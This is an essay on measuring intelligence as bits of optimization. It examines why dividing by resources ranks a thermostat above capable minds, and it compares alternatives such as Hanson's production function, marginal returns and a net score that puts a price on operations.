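# Why dividing optimization by resources ranks thermostats above capable agents, and what can replace the ratio

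## Bits of optimization, division by resources, and the thermostat problem

Researchers in artificial intelligence have proposed dozens of definitions of intelligence, many of which amount to an ability to achieve goals. Turning such a definition into a measure requires deciding how to quantify achievement and whether to account for the resources used. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed measuring achievement in bits, according to how rarely a random choice would do as well, and dividing the bits by the resources the system used. MIRI later adopted this ratio as its working definition of intelligence.

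Taken literally, the ratio of optimization to resources ranks simple devices far above capable ones. A thermostat achieves very little, but it uses so few resources that it scores higher than a mind that does a great deal of thinking. Without the division, though, a system that merely tries every possibility would rank as brilliant.

### Counting bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, set out the measure of achievement, and *Measuring Optimization Power* gave it in full six weeks later. It needs two ingredients. One is a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst by the system's own lights. The other is a way of measuring how much of the space of outcomes a given set takes up; where the outcomes form a finite list, counting them is enough. One then counts the outcomes at least as good as the one the system achieved (the achieved outcome included), divides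 by the number of all outcomes, and takes minus the base-2 logarithm of that share:

O = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

Suppose a search can end in any of eight outcomes and ends in the second best. Two of the eight, or one quarter, are at least as good as the outcome it reached. Since one quarter is 2⁻², the search achieved 2 bits of optimization. Reaching the best outcome would have been 3 bits, and reaching the fourth best would have been 1 bit. Reaching the worst would have been 0 bits, because all eight outcomes are at least as good as the worst.

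The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. A one-in-a-million target is about 20 bits. Yudkowsky's example of a much smaller target is a play as good as Shakespeare's, which nobody would get from a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book. Logarithms also let us add bits across unrelated tasks. If a system hits a one-in-eight target on one task (3 bits) and a one-in-four target on another (2 bits), it has done something that would happen by chance once in 32 tries, which is 5 bits.

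The bits measure how rare a result would be under random selection, not how hard it was to get. The count also depends on the preference ordering and the measure over outcomes. Dividing up the outcomes differently changes the count, and one of Yudkowsky's readers asked early on how to choose a measure for real problems, where solutions do not come as a list. Yudkowsky accepted that nobody can compute the figure exactly for most real problems, and compared it to ideal Bayesian reasoning, a standard that practical methods approximate.

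### Why Yudkowsky divided by resources

The count ignores the resources a search uses. Tim Tyler pointed out in a comment under *Optimization* that if one leaves out the number of evaluations, the time and the resources, the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which tries every possibility and keeps the best one. In a space of a million outcomes, exhaustive search scores the full 20 bits, and a more insightful method cannot score higher. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2011) similarly noted that brute force is the simplest algorithm to discover and understand, and that it gives exact answers to the hardest computational problems, but is so inefficient that people rarely consider it for instances of any significant size.

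Exhaustive search scores more bits of optimization after ten years than after ten minutes, and more again on a larger computer, so anyone with money could raise the score without having a new idea. If the machine and deadline are fixed, exhaustive search seldom finishes, and a system still working through the possibilities when its time runs out has achieved little and scores few bits.

Tyler's complaint applies to bits alone, and Yudkowsky had already proposed dividing by resources in the essay Tyler was commenting on. Yudkowsky gave somewhat different reasons for doing so. A senior AI researcher had once suggested measuring an AI system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. This reminded Yudkowsky of a remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra that programmers should count lines of code as "lines spent" rather than "lines produced". By the same logic,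 memory and processing power should count as resources used.

The other reason for dividing by resources was evolution. Natural selection has produced the butterfly, which human engineers could not yet build, so a measure of achievement alone might well rank evolution above them. Yudkowsky still wanted to be able to call evolution stupid by human standards, because it needed a global ecosystem of millions of species to produce its designs, while engineers use vastly less time and material.

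The economist Robin Hanson supplied a further motive when he asked, in a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, how this quantity differed from wealth and power, which also let people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky answered on 28 October 2008 in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*. He proposed measuring intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources needed, or by the amount of earlier optimization that went into building the system. The first denominator is the one that caught on. It gives the ratio score O/R, where R is resources, usually counted in computational operations. The score is the average return on resources in bits per operation.

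MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* reached the same ratio by comparing two agents that are about equally good at shaping the world to their preferences. One needs far more resources to do it, so the other seems to be optimizing more intelligently. The concern about leaving resources out persists in Patel's (2026) *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, which points out that if intelligence means achieving one's goals across many domains, Stalin would outrank everyone else in history. Counting the goals he achieved doesn't separate his own ability from the power of the state he controlled.

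So there are good reasons to take into account the resources a system uses, but a small example raises doubt about whether dividing by them is the right way to do it.

### A thermostat, two minds and a blind search

If a room's uncontrolled temperature is equally likely to fall in any of 32 bands, a thermostat that keeps it in the one band its owner wants achieves 5 bits of optimization, because that band is 1/32 of the possibilities. We can assume the thermostat uses 1,000 operations to do this. A thermostat is a fair example in a discussion of minds because MIRI quotes with approval the roboticist James Albus, who wrote in 1991 that a useful definition of intelligence should cover machines from the thermostat to the most sophisticated computer that could be built.

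Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) describes two minds. Mind A gets 40 bits of optimization from a trillion operations, and mind B gets 80 bits from two trillion.

The fourth system is blind search, which draws outcomes at random and keeps the best. The best of N draws lies, on average, in the top 1/(N+1) of all outcomes, so N draws yield log₂(N+1) bits, or about log₂ N when N is large. A thousand draws give about 10 bits, a million about 20, and a trillion about 40. Each doubling of N adds about one bit. For simplicity, we count each draw as one operation. This overstates blind search's efficiency, because drawing and checking an outcome would take more operations in practice. At 1,000 operations per draw, a trillion operations would yield only about 30 bits.

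| System | Bits (O) | Operations (R) | Bits per operation (O/R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 5 | 1,000 | 0.005 |
| Mind A | 40 | 10¹² | 4×10⁻¹¹ |
| Mind B | 80 | 2×10¹² | 4×10⁻¹¹ |
| Blind search | about 40 | 10¹² | about 4×10⁻¹¹ |

The thermostat leads by a factor of 125 million. Disputes over the exact inputs won't close a gap that large. If the thermostat had needed a hundred million operations instead of a thousand, it would still be more than 1,000 times ahead. If the room had only two temperature bands, the thermostat would achieve 1 bit and lead by a factor of 25 million. Mind A would have to get five billion bits out of its trillion operations to match the original thermostat.

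The ratio also puts mind A, mind B and blind search in a three-way tie below the thermostat, which is nearly as bad. On these generous terms, that may be the right verdict on mind A, but blind search would need about 1.2×10²⁴ draws to reach 80 bits, some 600 billion times the operations that mind B used. Yudkowsky brought up the two minds to concede much the same point, that equal ratios need not mean equally good designs. Hanson wanted to replace the ratio with a production function, which in economics describes how output varies with each input.

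The quotient has no term for breadth, although Yudkowsky's full phrase was "efficient cross-domain optimization" and a defender might exclude the thermostat because it works in only one domain. Totaling bits and operations over many tasks would account for breadth, but it helps less than one might expect. Suppose the thermostat and mind A each face a thousand different tasks. The thermostat uses 1,000 operations on each, achieving 5 bits on the one task that involves a room and none on the others, while mind A achieves 40 bits on every task using a trillion operations each time. The thermostat now has 5 bits for a million operations, or 5×10⁻⁶ bits per operation, which is 125,000 times mind A's score. It would take 125 million tasks to bring them level. MIRI, which called its own definition imprecise, suggested as a next step fixing a standard range of preferences and environments and then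 applying a penalty for resource use. Fixing the range deals with breadth, but the form of the penalty still determines which system ranks higher.

### Why the average return favors small systems

The numbers in the example are invented, but the pattern is general. A design's returns curve plots how many bits it can achieve at each level of resources. The ratio score at any point on the curve is bits divided by resources, which is the slope of a straight line from the origin to that point. The marginal return is the slope of the curve itself at that point, meaning the extra bits from one more operation.

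The average return, O/R, rises when one more operation adds more bits than the average so far, and falls when it adds fewer. The rate at which O/R changes as R grows is (marginal return − average return) ÷ R.

If returns diminish from the first operation, the marginal return is always below the average, because the average includes the larger returns from earlier operations. The ratio therefore falls as the design scales up, and is highest at the smallest scale at which the design runs at all. Blind search behaves like this. One draw is worth 1 bit, for a score of 1 bit per operation. Getting 2 bits takes 3 draws and getting 3 bits takes 7, so the score drops to 0.67 and then to 0.43. By a thousand draws it is about 0.01, twice the thermostat's score. A blind search too small to be useful outscores the same search at full size by a factor of billions.

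Many real systems have to use some resources before they achieve anything. A program has to load, and a mind has to take in the situation before it can plan. The returns curve stays at zero until the system has covered this fixed overhead, then climbs with diminishing returns. The average return starts at zero, rises while the marginal return is above it, peaks where the two are equal, and then falls as before. With a fixed overhead, therefore, the smallest version of a design need not have the best score.

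Adding a fixed cost of 1,000 operations to blind search shows the effect:

| Draws | Bits | Score without overhead | Score with 1,000 operations of overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0010 |
| 31 | 5 | 0.16 | 0.0048 |
| 225 | 7.8 | 0.035 | 0.0064 |
| 1,023 | 10 | 0.0098 | 0.0049 |
| 1,048,575 | 20 | 0.000019 | 0.000019 |

The right-hand column peaks at about 225 draws, where one more draw adds roughly 0.0064 bits, the same as the average. A version with a single draw scores a sixth as much. By a million draws the overhead is too small to matter, so the two columns agree.

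This gives some support to keeping the ratio, because a given design can't get the best score by shrinking to nothing. But it does little for comparisons between different designs. Suppose a more ambitious blind search needs a trillion operations before its first draw. Its score peaks at around 43 billion draws, with 35 bits of optimization and about 3.4×10⁻¹¹ bits per operation. The thermostat's score is still nearly 150 million times higher. A heavy overhead increases the size at which a design scores best, but it also lowers that best score, so a device with hardly any overhead keeps its lead.

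Returns on resources don't have to diminish. If minds A and B were the same design at two sizes, their figures would show constant returns between those sizes. If a design's marginal return stayed above its average return, its ratio would rise as it grew, but the returns would have to be extraordinary to make up a deficit of eight orders of magnitude.

### A supercomputer and a phone

A reader of the October 2008 essay later illustrated the objection with two AIs. One runs on a supercomputer and thinks at the level of a third-grader. The other runs on a phone, thinks at the level of a second-grader, and uses a thousandth of the resources. People would call the supercomputer more intelligent, however wasteful it is. Yet if each school grade counts as one unit of achievement, the phone's ratio of achievement to resources is about 667 times higher. The reader argued that "intelligence" in ordinary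 English refers to power, which is separate from efficiency in computers just as it is in heat engines, and proposed "powerful generalized optimization" as a better phrase than Yudkowsky's.

This conflicts less than it appears to with the intuition behind MIRI's two agents, where the frugal one seemed smarter.

MIRI compared systems that achieve the same thing with different resources, while Yudkowsky compared what evolution and human engineers achieve with equal resources. In each comparison, one system is at least as good on both achievement and resource use, so the two can be ranked without arithmetic. The supercomputer is better on one measure and worse on the other, as is mind A compared with the thermostat. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* acknowledges that the argument from equal resources supports only a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs unranked. Dividing bits by resources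 ranks every pair by assuming that using half the resources exactly makes up for achieving half the bits. Nothing in the case for counting resources supports that exchange rate.

### Two tests for a better score

The same essay lists what Yudkowsky wanted from a definition of intelligence, and two of its demands serve as tests for any replacement.

Yudkowsky held that a definition of intelligence should recognize very high intelligence in something that could build a Dyson sphere (a shell of collectors around a star). It should not assign a very high level to anything that could not build a wooden wagon, "even if it wanted to, and had hands". A thermostat with hands would not build a wagon. This suggests a thermostat test, which a score passes if it ranks a large capable agent above a thermostat. The test is weaker than Yudkowsky's requirement because it checks only the order of the two scores.

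The other demand is that natural selection should not look as intelligent as humans. Yudkowsky argued that human engineers, given 3.85 billion years and the chance to run 10⁴⁴ experiments, would produce things overwhelmingly superior to biology. Even if each experiment were no better than a blind draw, together they would yield about 146 bits, well above mind B's 80. This is the reason for the brute-force test, which a score passes if adding blind draws, or copies of the same system working on separate tasks, does not raise a system's rank when its design is no better.

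Bits alone pass the thermostat test, since the agent scores 40 or 80 bits and the thermostat scores 5, but they fail the brute-force test because every doubling of the draws adds a bit. The ratio fails the thermostat test because the thermostat's ratio is 125 million times the agent's. It does much better against brute force. Adding copies multiplies bits and operations by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same, and further draws lower it wherever returns diminish from the start. However, a blind search with 1,000 operations of overhead can still raise its ratio by drawing more, up to about the 225th draw.

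## A short program that scores ten million bits

The thermostat beats minds A and B only once we divide by resources, but a trivial program can win on bits alone. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essays gave an example in 2008. In his replies, Yudkowsky called the commenter only Toby. This was probably the philosopher Toby Ord, who signed a comment on another of the essays.

The comment, which appeared under *Measuring Optimization Power* and again under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, describes two tasks. The first is to output 10 million binary digits so that no two neighbors are equal. Only two strings qualify, 0101… and 1010…. The comment mistakenly gives the solutions as "all 1s, all 0s", but the number of solutions is still two, so the error doesn't affect the arithmetic.

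Two of the eight three-digit binary strings alternate (010 and 101). That is a quarter of them, so an alternating string of three digits scores 2 bits. Only one of the two possible values for each further digit continues the pattern, which adds 1 bit per digit, so an alternating string of ten million digits scores 9,999,999 bits.

The 19-character Python program `print("01"*5000000)` scores ten million bits. If we count one operation per digit, it uses 10 million operations, so its ratio score is about 1 bit per operation. That is 200 times the thermostat's score and 25 billion times mind B's. The program also achieves about 125,000 times as many bits as mind B, so it would win even without the division, and a larger number in the code would raise its bit count further.

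The second task is to output 10 million digits that make a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file, which at a common quality setting lasts a little over a minute. More than two such files would please a listener, so the song scores fewer bits than the alternating string. According to the comment, the song has millions of times as many solutions, but a million times as many lowers the score by only about 20 bits out of ten million. The real difference is probably larger. If a tenth of the digits could take either value without spoiling the song, it would score at most nine million bits, and a less fussy listener would lower the figure further. Yet a program that composes pleasant songs is far harder to write than one that alternates 0s and 1s.

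The commenter then asked about a string that solves a large travelling salesman problem by encoding the shortest route through a set of cities. Suppose that only two strings of 10 million digits encode a shortest route. (The comment says 100 million, but its author later treated the two tasks as equal in bits.) The answer then scores 9,999,999 bits, the same as the alternating string. The score depends only on the share of strings that qualify, not on how much work it takes to find one.

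### Smooth landscapes

Shane Legg, a computer scientist who had worked on definitions of machine intelligence and later co-founded DeepMind, had already raised this objection under *Optimization*. We can picture the possible outcomes as a landscape where better ones lie higher. Legg pointed out that a tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the ground slopes smoothly up to it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the landscape has little structure or its slopes lead the wrong way.

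Another commenter, Phil Goetz, expressed the easy case as maximizing y = −|x|, where x is a list of coordinates and |x| is the distance from the origin. The best point is the origin, and every step toward it raises y. Goetz noted that widening the range or adding coordinates can make this space as large as one likes without making the problem harder.

Suppose x has a million coordinates, each a whole number from −512 to 511. Each coordinate has 1,024 possible values, so setting one to zero scores 10 bits and setting them all to zero scores 10 million. A program can go through the coordinates in turn, moving each one step at a time in whichever direction raises y until no step helps. That takes at most about 512 steps per coordinate, or roughly 500 million in total. With two million coordinates, the same code would run for twice as long and score twice as many bits.

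By contrast, opening a combination lock with 2⁴⁰ combinations (about 1.1 trillion) scores only 40 bits. If the lock gives no hint until it opens, trying the combinations one by one takes about 550 billion attempts on average, and no method does better. Mind A's 40 bits from a trillion operations would be a good result on this lock but a very poor one on Goetz's slope.

| System | Bits (O) | Operations (R) | Bits per operation (O/R) |
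|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating program | 9,999,999 | 10⁷ | about 1 |
| Step-by-step climb on Goetz's slope | 10⁷ | about 5×10⁸ | about 0.02 |
| Thermostat | 5 | 1,000 | 0.005 |
| Trying every combination of the lock | 40 | about 5.5×10¹¹ | about 7×10⁻¹¹ |
| Mind B | 80 | 2×10¹² | 4×10⁻¹¹ |

Legg thought that Yudkowsky could reject the objection only if he believed strongly in the no-free-lunch theorems. According to these theorems, every search method does only as well as blind search when we average over all possible landscapes. If every landscape were equally likely, we could therefore estimate how long a target takes to find from its size. But most tasks that people care about have some structure, and a method that exploits it can do far better than blind search.

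### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky told Legg to distinguish between the difficulty of a problem (the mental effort it seems to need), the optimization power exerted in solving it, and the intelligence used to solve it. What counts as trivial depends on how intelligent one is to begin with. Simple hill climbing might have seemed much harder to Archimedes than it does to a modern programmer.

In the discussion of *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader objected that climbing a single hill seems less powerful than finding the highest peak in a range. Yudkowsky replied that researchers had recently produced a program that plays provably correct checkers. By the reader's reasoning, playing checkers would now require no optimization power.

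This is a fair defense of bits as a measure of what a system achieves, since it would be odd if a checkers player's achievement shrank whenever somebody else found a shortcut. But Yudkowsky had introduced the measure as a way "to quantify the power of a mind", and Legg answered that a simple algorithm on modest hardware could get a massive score without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense. If the score measures only optimization power, we have to identify minds by their intelligence, which Yudkowsky defined as the same bits divided by resources. The alternating program does even better on that ratio. Requiring success in many domains helps only slowly, because mind A, at 40 bits a task, would need 250,000 tasks to match the program's score on one.

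Yudkowsky replied to Toby that the alternating task looks easy because Toby could see the short program at once, so inventing it took no apparent effort. Yudkowsky had made a similar point to Legg about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. After a fixed effort, its programmers could win as many games as they liked by pressing a button. *Measuring Optimization Power* adds that people who see an obvious program for producing many solutions will be no more impressed by all the solutions together than by the writing of the program.

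At eight bits per character, the line of Python is 152 bits long, so a random string of that length has a 1 in 2¹⁵² chance of matching it. Inventing it is therefore worth at most 152 bits, leaving aside the work of creating Python. If we credited the program with no more than this, its score would drop from ten million to 152, which is still above mind B's 80. Under the same rule, all of Deep Blue's victories together would count for no more than the writing of its code, and the same would hold for any other AI that people had programmed. Yudkowsky did not want that result, and insisted that Deep Blue was a more powerful optimizer than Kasparov. The reply accounts for why the alternating program fails to impress us, but it is not a reason to lower the program's score.

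Dividing by the optimization that went into inventing the system, the alternative offered in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, doesn't help either. The alternating program would then score nearly 66,000 bits for each bit of earlier optimization. Mind B could match that only if its whole design had taken about a thousandth of a bit of optimization.

Yudkowsky also asked Toby to imagine trying random strings on a black-box tester that only accepts or rejects them. Finding an alternating string would then take about 2⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹ tries on average, and finding a song would take fewer. This is correct only for blind search. One commenter replied that this changed the problem, and that the alternating string would still be much easier to find than the song if the tester graded each string on a scale from bad to good.

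Suppose the tester grades a file by the number of digits before the first mistake. A program that has no information about the rule can flip the digits one at a time from left to right, keeping each flip that raises the grade, and finish in about ten million tests. A tester that graded songs would help much less, because most random files would sound like noise, and changing one digit of noise rarely brings it closer to a tune.

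*Economic Definition of Intelligence?* accepts that some spaces are easier to search than others, but argues that there is no absolute easiness apart from random selection. On a smooth slope, natural selection would move in small steps, while a human would use calculus to jump ahead, and Yudkowsky asked which of these gave the "inherent easiness" of the space. Ease does depend on the searcher, but both of these searchers would find the slope far easier than the combination lock. Yudkowsky also told Toby that the alternating program appears very early in an ordering of possible programs, which makes the task easy in a sense that doesn't depend much on human tastes.

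A more promising reply is that an optimizer should reach the same goal from many starting points. Yudkowsky said that it may not be useful to describe something as optimizing unless it does this. This condition would rule out a program that prints one fixed string, because the program has no obvious goal beyond its output. But a slightly longer program could take any string of 10 million digits and work from left to right, flipping each digit that matches the one before it. It would always end with an alternating string, using only a few operations per digit. The climb on Goetz's slope also meets the condition without any change.

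### Why a better denominator is not enough

The alternating program achieves more bits than mind B and uses fewer operations. If we compare the two by their bits, even the partial ordering that Yudkowsky was prepared to fall back on ranks the program first. Any score that rises with bits and falls with resources does the same, whatever exponent or logarithm we apply to the resources.

Excluding systems that use few resources would not exclude the program, because it could run longer. With mind B's two trillion operations, it could print two trillion digits and score about two trillion bits. Dividing by time instead of operations has a different problem. A reader pointed out in *Seq Rerun Measuring Optimization Power* in 2012 that bits per second are proportional to clock speed, but speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold would not make it intelligent.

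The numerator has to change too. One option is to give simple strings more weight instead of treating all strings as equally likely. Suppose a string gets a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. An alternating string then scores at most about 152 bits instead of ten million. But this also lowers the score for solving the travelling salesman problem. Given the list of cities, a program that tries every route is short, so the answer would score few bits however many years it took to compute.

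Yudkowsky objected that people who change the weights are bringing their own intelligence into the problem. Legg had made a related point about redrawing a hard landscape as an easy one. Listing the outcomes from best to worst always makes the choice easy, but whoever makes the list has already solved the problem.

The reader who had compared one hill with a range of peaks suggested defining optimization power over a class of landscapes. A simple hill climber would then score lower because it gets stuck on the lower peaks of a mountain range. This removes the advantage of being built for one easy task, but somebody has to choose the class. Toby said the class presumably couldn't include every possible problem, because of the no-free-lunch theorems. He asked Yudkowsky for an example of measuring intelligence over a set of domains, but nobody in the thread gave one.

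## Hanson's production function: marginal instead of average returns

Even a perfect way of counting bits would not settle how to account for resources. Robin Hanson objected to the ratio as soon as Yudkowsky proposed it. When Yudkowsky asked how else one might measure output, Hanson replied that he could accept bits for the sake of argument. His main point was that simply dividing by the resources used "makes little sense".

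Hanson's alternative, the production function, keeps the inputs separate. A farm's harvest, for example, depends on land, labor and fertilizer. An economist can ask how much more grain one more bag of fertilizer would yield on the same land with the same workers. The answer is a partial derivative, the rate at which output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. For a mind, the inputs might be operations, memory and data.

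Hanson's function also includes features of the system itself, so it has two kinds of derivative. One measures how many more bits a system would achieve with more computing, and the other how many more it would achieve with a better design and the same computing. He modeled the second kind on research on IQ, which he described as a feature of human brains. Many researchers have studied how people's output varies with IQ when their other inputs stay within a normal range.

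The derivative with respect to design is closer to what people mean by intelligence, but calculating it requires a scale for measuring designs. IQ tests provide one for humans, but nothing comparable covers both a thermostat and mind B. Hanson acknowledged that it would be hard to decide which features count as a system's intelligence and to group different tasks and inputs together. Yudkowsky added that data on the market value of IQ cover only differences among humans, and asked how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund.

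### What Yudkowsky conceded

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* Yudkowsky agreed that dividing by resources was "very naive". He had meant it mostly as a reminder to pay attention to resources, and did not think anyone could turn it into a single useful figure. He thought mind B was probably better designed than mind A, despite their equal ratios. One reader replied that we can't compare them without knowing how each would do with the other's resources. With two trillion operations, mind A might achieve 100 bits or still only 40. A production function would contain this information, which the ratio leaves out.

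Yudkowsky doubted that a derivative was much better, because it still divides output by resources, only in smaller amounts. Some of his objections apply to both methods. Division suits fungible things, whose units are interchangeable, such as operations. The products of thought mostly aren't fungible, since two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. If someone draws on a thousand memories to write an essay, it is unclear how many units of anything went in or came out. A production function also takes the steps of production for granted, but a creative mind may find a route to its goal that makes some of them unnecessary.

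Economists usually compare unlike things by their market prices. Yudkowsky objected that this relies on hedge funds to value things, and that a society whose hedge funds are stupid will value things badly. We also can't use an economy's own prices to measure how smart that economy is.

Prices inside a single mind raise the same difficulty. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had pointed out that an AI that allocates its computing power well will reach a point where moving a little of it from one task to another gains nothing. Expected utility then works as a kind of internal currency. But if a mind values one unit of memory as highly as two units of processing, memory may really be worth twice as much, or the mind may just be bad at using its processors.

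Yudkowsky therefore fell back on the partial ordering, which compares systems given the same resources. This ordering doesn't settle whether mind A ranks above the thermostat, because their returns curves cross and the answer depends on the budget. With a trillion operations each, mind A achieves 40 bits and the thermostat achieves 5. With 1,000 each, the thermostat still achieves 5, while mind A has probably not finished taking in its situation.

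### Twice the power from three times the resources

In a later forum discussion, a commenter asked whether doubling an AI's optimization power by tripling its resources would make it less intelligent. By the ratio it would, because its score would fall by a third. After ten such improvements, the AI would have 1,024 times its original power and 59,049 times the resources, and its score would be less than 2% of what it was. The commenter pointed out that an AI could become powerful enough to take over the world this way while its measured intelligence became extremely low. The same definition might rank ants above mice, since a mouse has a vastly larger brain.

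Another participant replied that any sensible agent with three times the resources should achieve at least three times as much, since it could do what it was already doing three times over. This is true if there are three separate tasks. Three thermostats in three rooms achieve 15 bits with 3,000 operations, the same ratio as one thermostat. But three thermostats in one room still achieve only 5 bits, and tripling the draws in a blind search adds only about 1.6 bits. The first commenter made a similar point about machine learning, where performance typically grows more slowly than resources. In many cases, there are proofs that no method can do better.

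Economists describe this kind of relationship by its elasticity, the percentage rise in output from a one percent rise in an input. Doubling output by tripling resources corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.63, because 3 to the power 0.63 is 2. Elasticity also equals the marginal return divided by the average return:

elasticity = (dO/dR) ÷ (O/R)

When elasticity is below 1, the average return falls as the system grows. Switching to marginal returns would not stop the score of the commenter's AI from falling as it improves. If its elasticity stays at 0.63, its marginal return is always 63% of its average return, so both fall by a third with each improvement.

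A defender of the ratio could count only the resources a task needs, so that being rich wouldn't lower anyone's score. As one commenter pointed out in another discussion, someone who can solve a problem for $5 can still solve it for $5 after receiving a million dollars. But this wouldn't help the AI in the example, because it needs the extra resources to achieve more.

### Scoring the next thousand operations

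We could still try using the marginal return as a score. Marginal scoring ignores what a system has achieved so far and counts only what it would gain from a little more computing:

marginal score = (bits with the extra operations − bits without them) ÷ extra operations

The table shows the gain from the next 1,000 operations at several points, assuming that mind A is a smaller version of mind B, that returns are constant between the two sizes, and that mind B has already reached the best available outcome.

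| System and starting point | Bits so far | Gain from the next 1,000 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Blind search, before its first draw | 0 | about 10 bits |
| Thermostat, before it starts | 0 | 5 bits |
| Mind A, after a trillion operations | 40 | 4×10⁻⁸ bits |
| Blind search, after a trillion draws | about 40 | 1.4×10⁻⁹ bits |
| Thermostat, with the room at the right temperature | 5 | 0 |
| Mind B, with its task solved | 80 | 0 |

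Once the room is at the right temperature, another 1,000 operations gain the thermostat nothing, so its score drops to zero and mind A overtakes it. Unfortunately, mind B's score is also zero because its task is done, so it ties with the thermostat despite having achieved 16 times as many bits. An agent still struggling with the task would outrank mind B.

At the other extreme, a system whose returns diminish from the first operation has its highest marginal return before it has done anything. The first thousand draws of a blind search gain about 250 million times as much as mind A's next thousand operations. If we measure the thermostat before it starts, its lead over mind A is again a factor of 125 million.

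The size of the step matters too. Suppose the thermostat achieves nothing until its last operation, which switches the heating on. If we measured one operation at a time, its marginal return would be zero for the first 999 operations and 5 bits per operation for the last.

A marginal return is the slope of a system's returns curve at one point. It doesn't describe the system as a whole or give its total return up to that point. To compare two systems by their marginal returns, we would have to choose a point on each curve, and we could rank either system first by choosing different points.

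Marginal scoring therefore can't reliably pass the thermostat test. It works better on brute force, because more draws lower a blind search's score, and each new copy on a new task brings the same return as the last. But a blind search also scores better if it stops early, even though stopping early doesn't improve its design.

### The sixth stool test

Economists use marginal returns mainly to decide whether to spend more on something, and for this they are much better than averages, as a well-known medical example shows. In 1975, Duncan Neuhauser and A. M. Lewicki analyzed a bowel cancer screening program that tested stools for hidden blood. At the time, the American Cancer Society recommended six tests per person.

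Baker's (1999) health economics lecture, *Cost-effectiveness analysis*, sets out their calculation. Out of 10,000 people, 72 have cancer. Each test detects 11 of every 12 cancers that earlier tests missed. Anyone who tests positive has a follow-up examination and takes no further stool tests. The costs include these examinations, many of which are for people without cancer.

| Tests per person | Cancers found | Total cost | Average cost per cancer found | Cost per extra cancer found by the last test |
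|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | $77,550 | $1,175 | $1,175 |
| 2 | 71.5 | $107,756 | $1,507 | $5,492 |
| 3 | 71.9583 | $130,283 | $1,811 | $49,150 |
| 4 | 71.9965 | $148,217 | $2,059 | $469,545 |
| 5 | 71.9997 | $163,255 | $2,267 | $4,724,666 |
| 6 | almost 72 | $175,749 | $2,441 | $47,104,652 |

Six tests cost an average of $2,441 per cancer found. The average is low because it includes the cancers found by the first test, which finds most of them. The sixth test costs only about $1.25 per person, but it would find one cancer for every 37.7 million people in the program. That is $47 million per cancer, about 19,000 times the average.

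Baker reports that the American Cancer Society recommended fewer tests after the article came out, but six samples remained common. *Screening for Colon Cancer* (Eddy, 1981), a study for the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, described the current practice as taking two samples a day for three days. Blood may be unevenly mixed in the stool, and some cancers bleed only from time to time.

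The $47 million figure led to a long dispute. Brown and Burrows (1990) challenged it in *The sixth stool guaiac test: $47 Million that never was*. (Guaiac is the plant resin used in the test.) In the same issue of the *Journal of Health Economics*, Gatsonis (1990) published a comment, *The long debate on the sixth guaiac test*, and called in its subtitle for moving on to new grounds.

There are good reasons to doubt the figure. The detection rate of 11 in 12 matches a result the physician David Greegor published in 1971, in which 11 of 12 patients with symptomless cancers tested positive. According to Eddy, Greegor had already described taking two samples a day for three days. If his 11 in 12 was the detection rate for all six samples together, and the samples are independent, each sample would detect only about 34% of the remaining cancers. The sixth would then find about three cancers per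 10,000 people, and if that round still cost about $12,500, each of those cancers would cost about $4,000 to find.

Eddy also called it "quite unrealistic" to assume a fixed detection rate, because a test is almost useless when a cancer is tiny and almost certain to work when it is very large. Even modest variation greatly changes the result for the sixth test. Suppose each test has a 50% chance of detecting the hardest tenth of the cancers and about a 96% chance of detecting the others. The first test still finds 11 out of 12 cancers, but the sixth now finds about 0.11 per 10,000 people instead of 0.0003. The sixth test's cost per extra cancer therefore falls from $47 million to about $110,000, while the average cost for the whole program rises only from $2,441 to about $2,445.

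The marginal return is the right quantity for deciding whether to run a sixth test, but it is much harder to estimate than the average return. It depends on the few cancers that five tests have missed, and a small study like Greegor's provides very little information about those. It is similarly hard to estimate what an AI system would gain from more computing if nobody has run it with that much computing.

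### Putting a price on operations

We can't decide when to stop testing just from the cost of each extra cancer found. Baker explains that we also need to put a dollar value on finding a cancer, and keep testing as long as finding the next one costs less than that. He compares the figures with kidney dialysis, which cost upwards of $50,000 a year, and with the more than $1 million that an American town spent to rescue a child from a well. A value of $50,000 per cancer would justify three tests, and a value of $1 million would justify four.

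The same method gives us another way to score optimization. We can set a price, p, on each operation and subtract the total cost from the bits achieved:

net score = O − p × R

Since the score is in bits, the price is in bits per operation. It represents what an operation could have achieved if we had used it for something else. A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* defined a resource in the same terms, as something that becomes unavailable for other goals once we use it for one.

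The table gives the net scores at two prices.

| System | Bits (O) | Operations (R) | Net score at 10⁻¹¹ bits per operation | Net score at 10⁻¹⁰ bits per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 5 | 1,000 | about 5 | about 5 |
| Mind A | 40 | 10¹² | 30 | −60 |
| Mind B | 80 | 2×10¹² | 60 | −120 |

At the lower rate of 10⁻¹¹ bits per operation, we deduct 20 bits for mind B's two trillion operations. That leaves it with 60, far more than the thermostat. At the higher rate of 10⁻¹⁰, we deduct 200 bits, which is more than mind B achieves. The deduction for the thermostat is almost zero at either rate. The tenfold increase reverses the order of all three systems, although none of them has changed. Mind B and the thermostat tie at about 3.75×10⁻¹¹ bits per operation.

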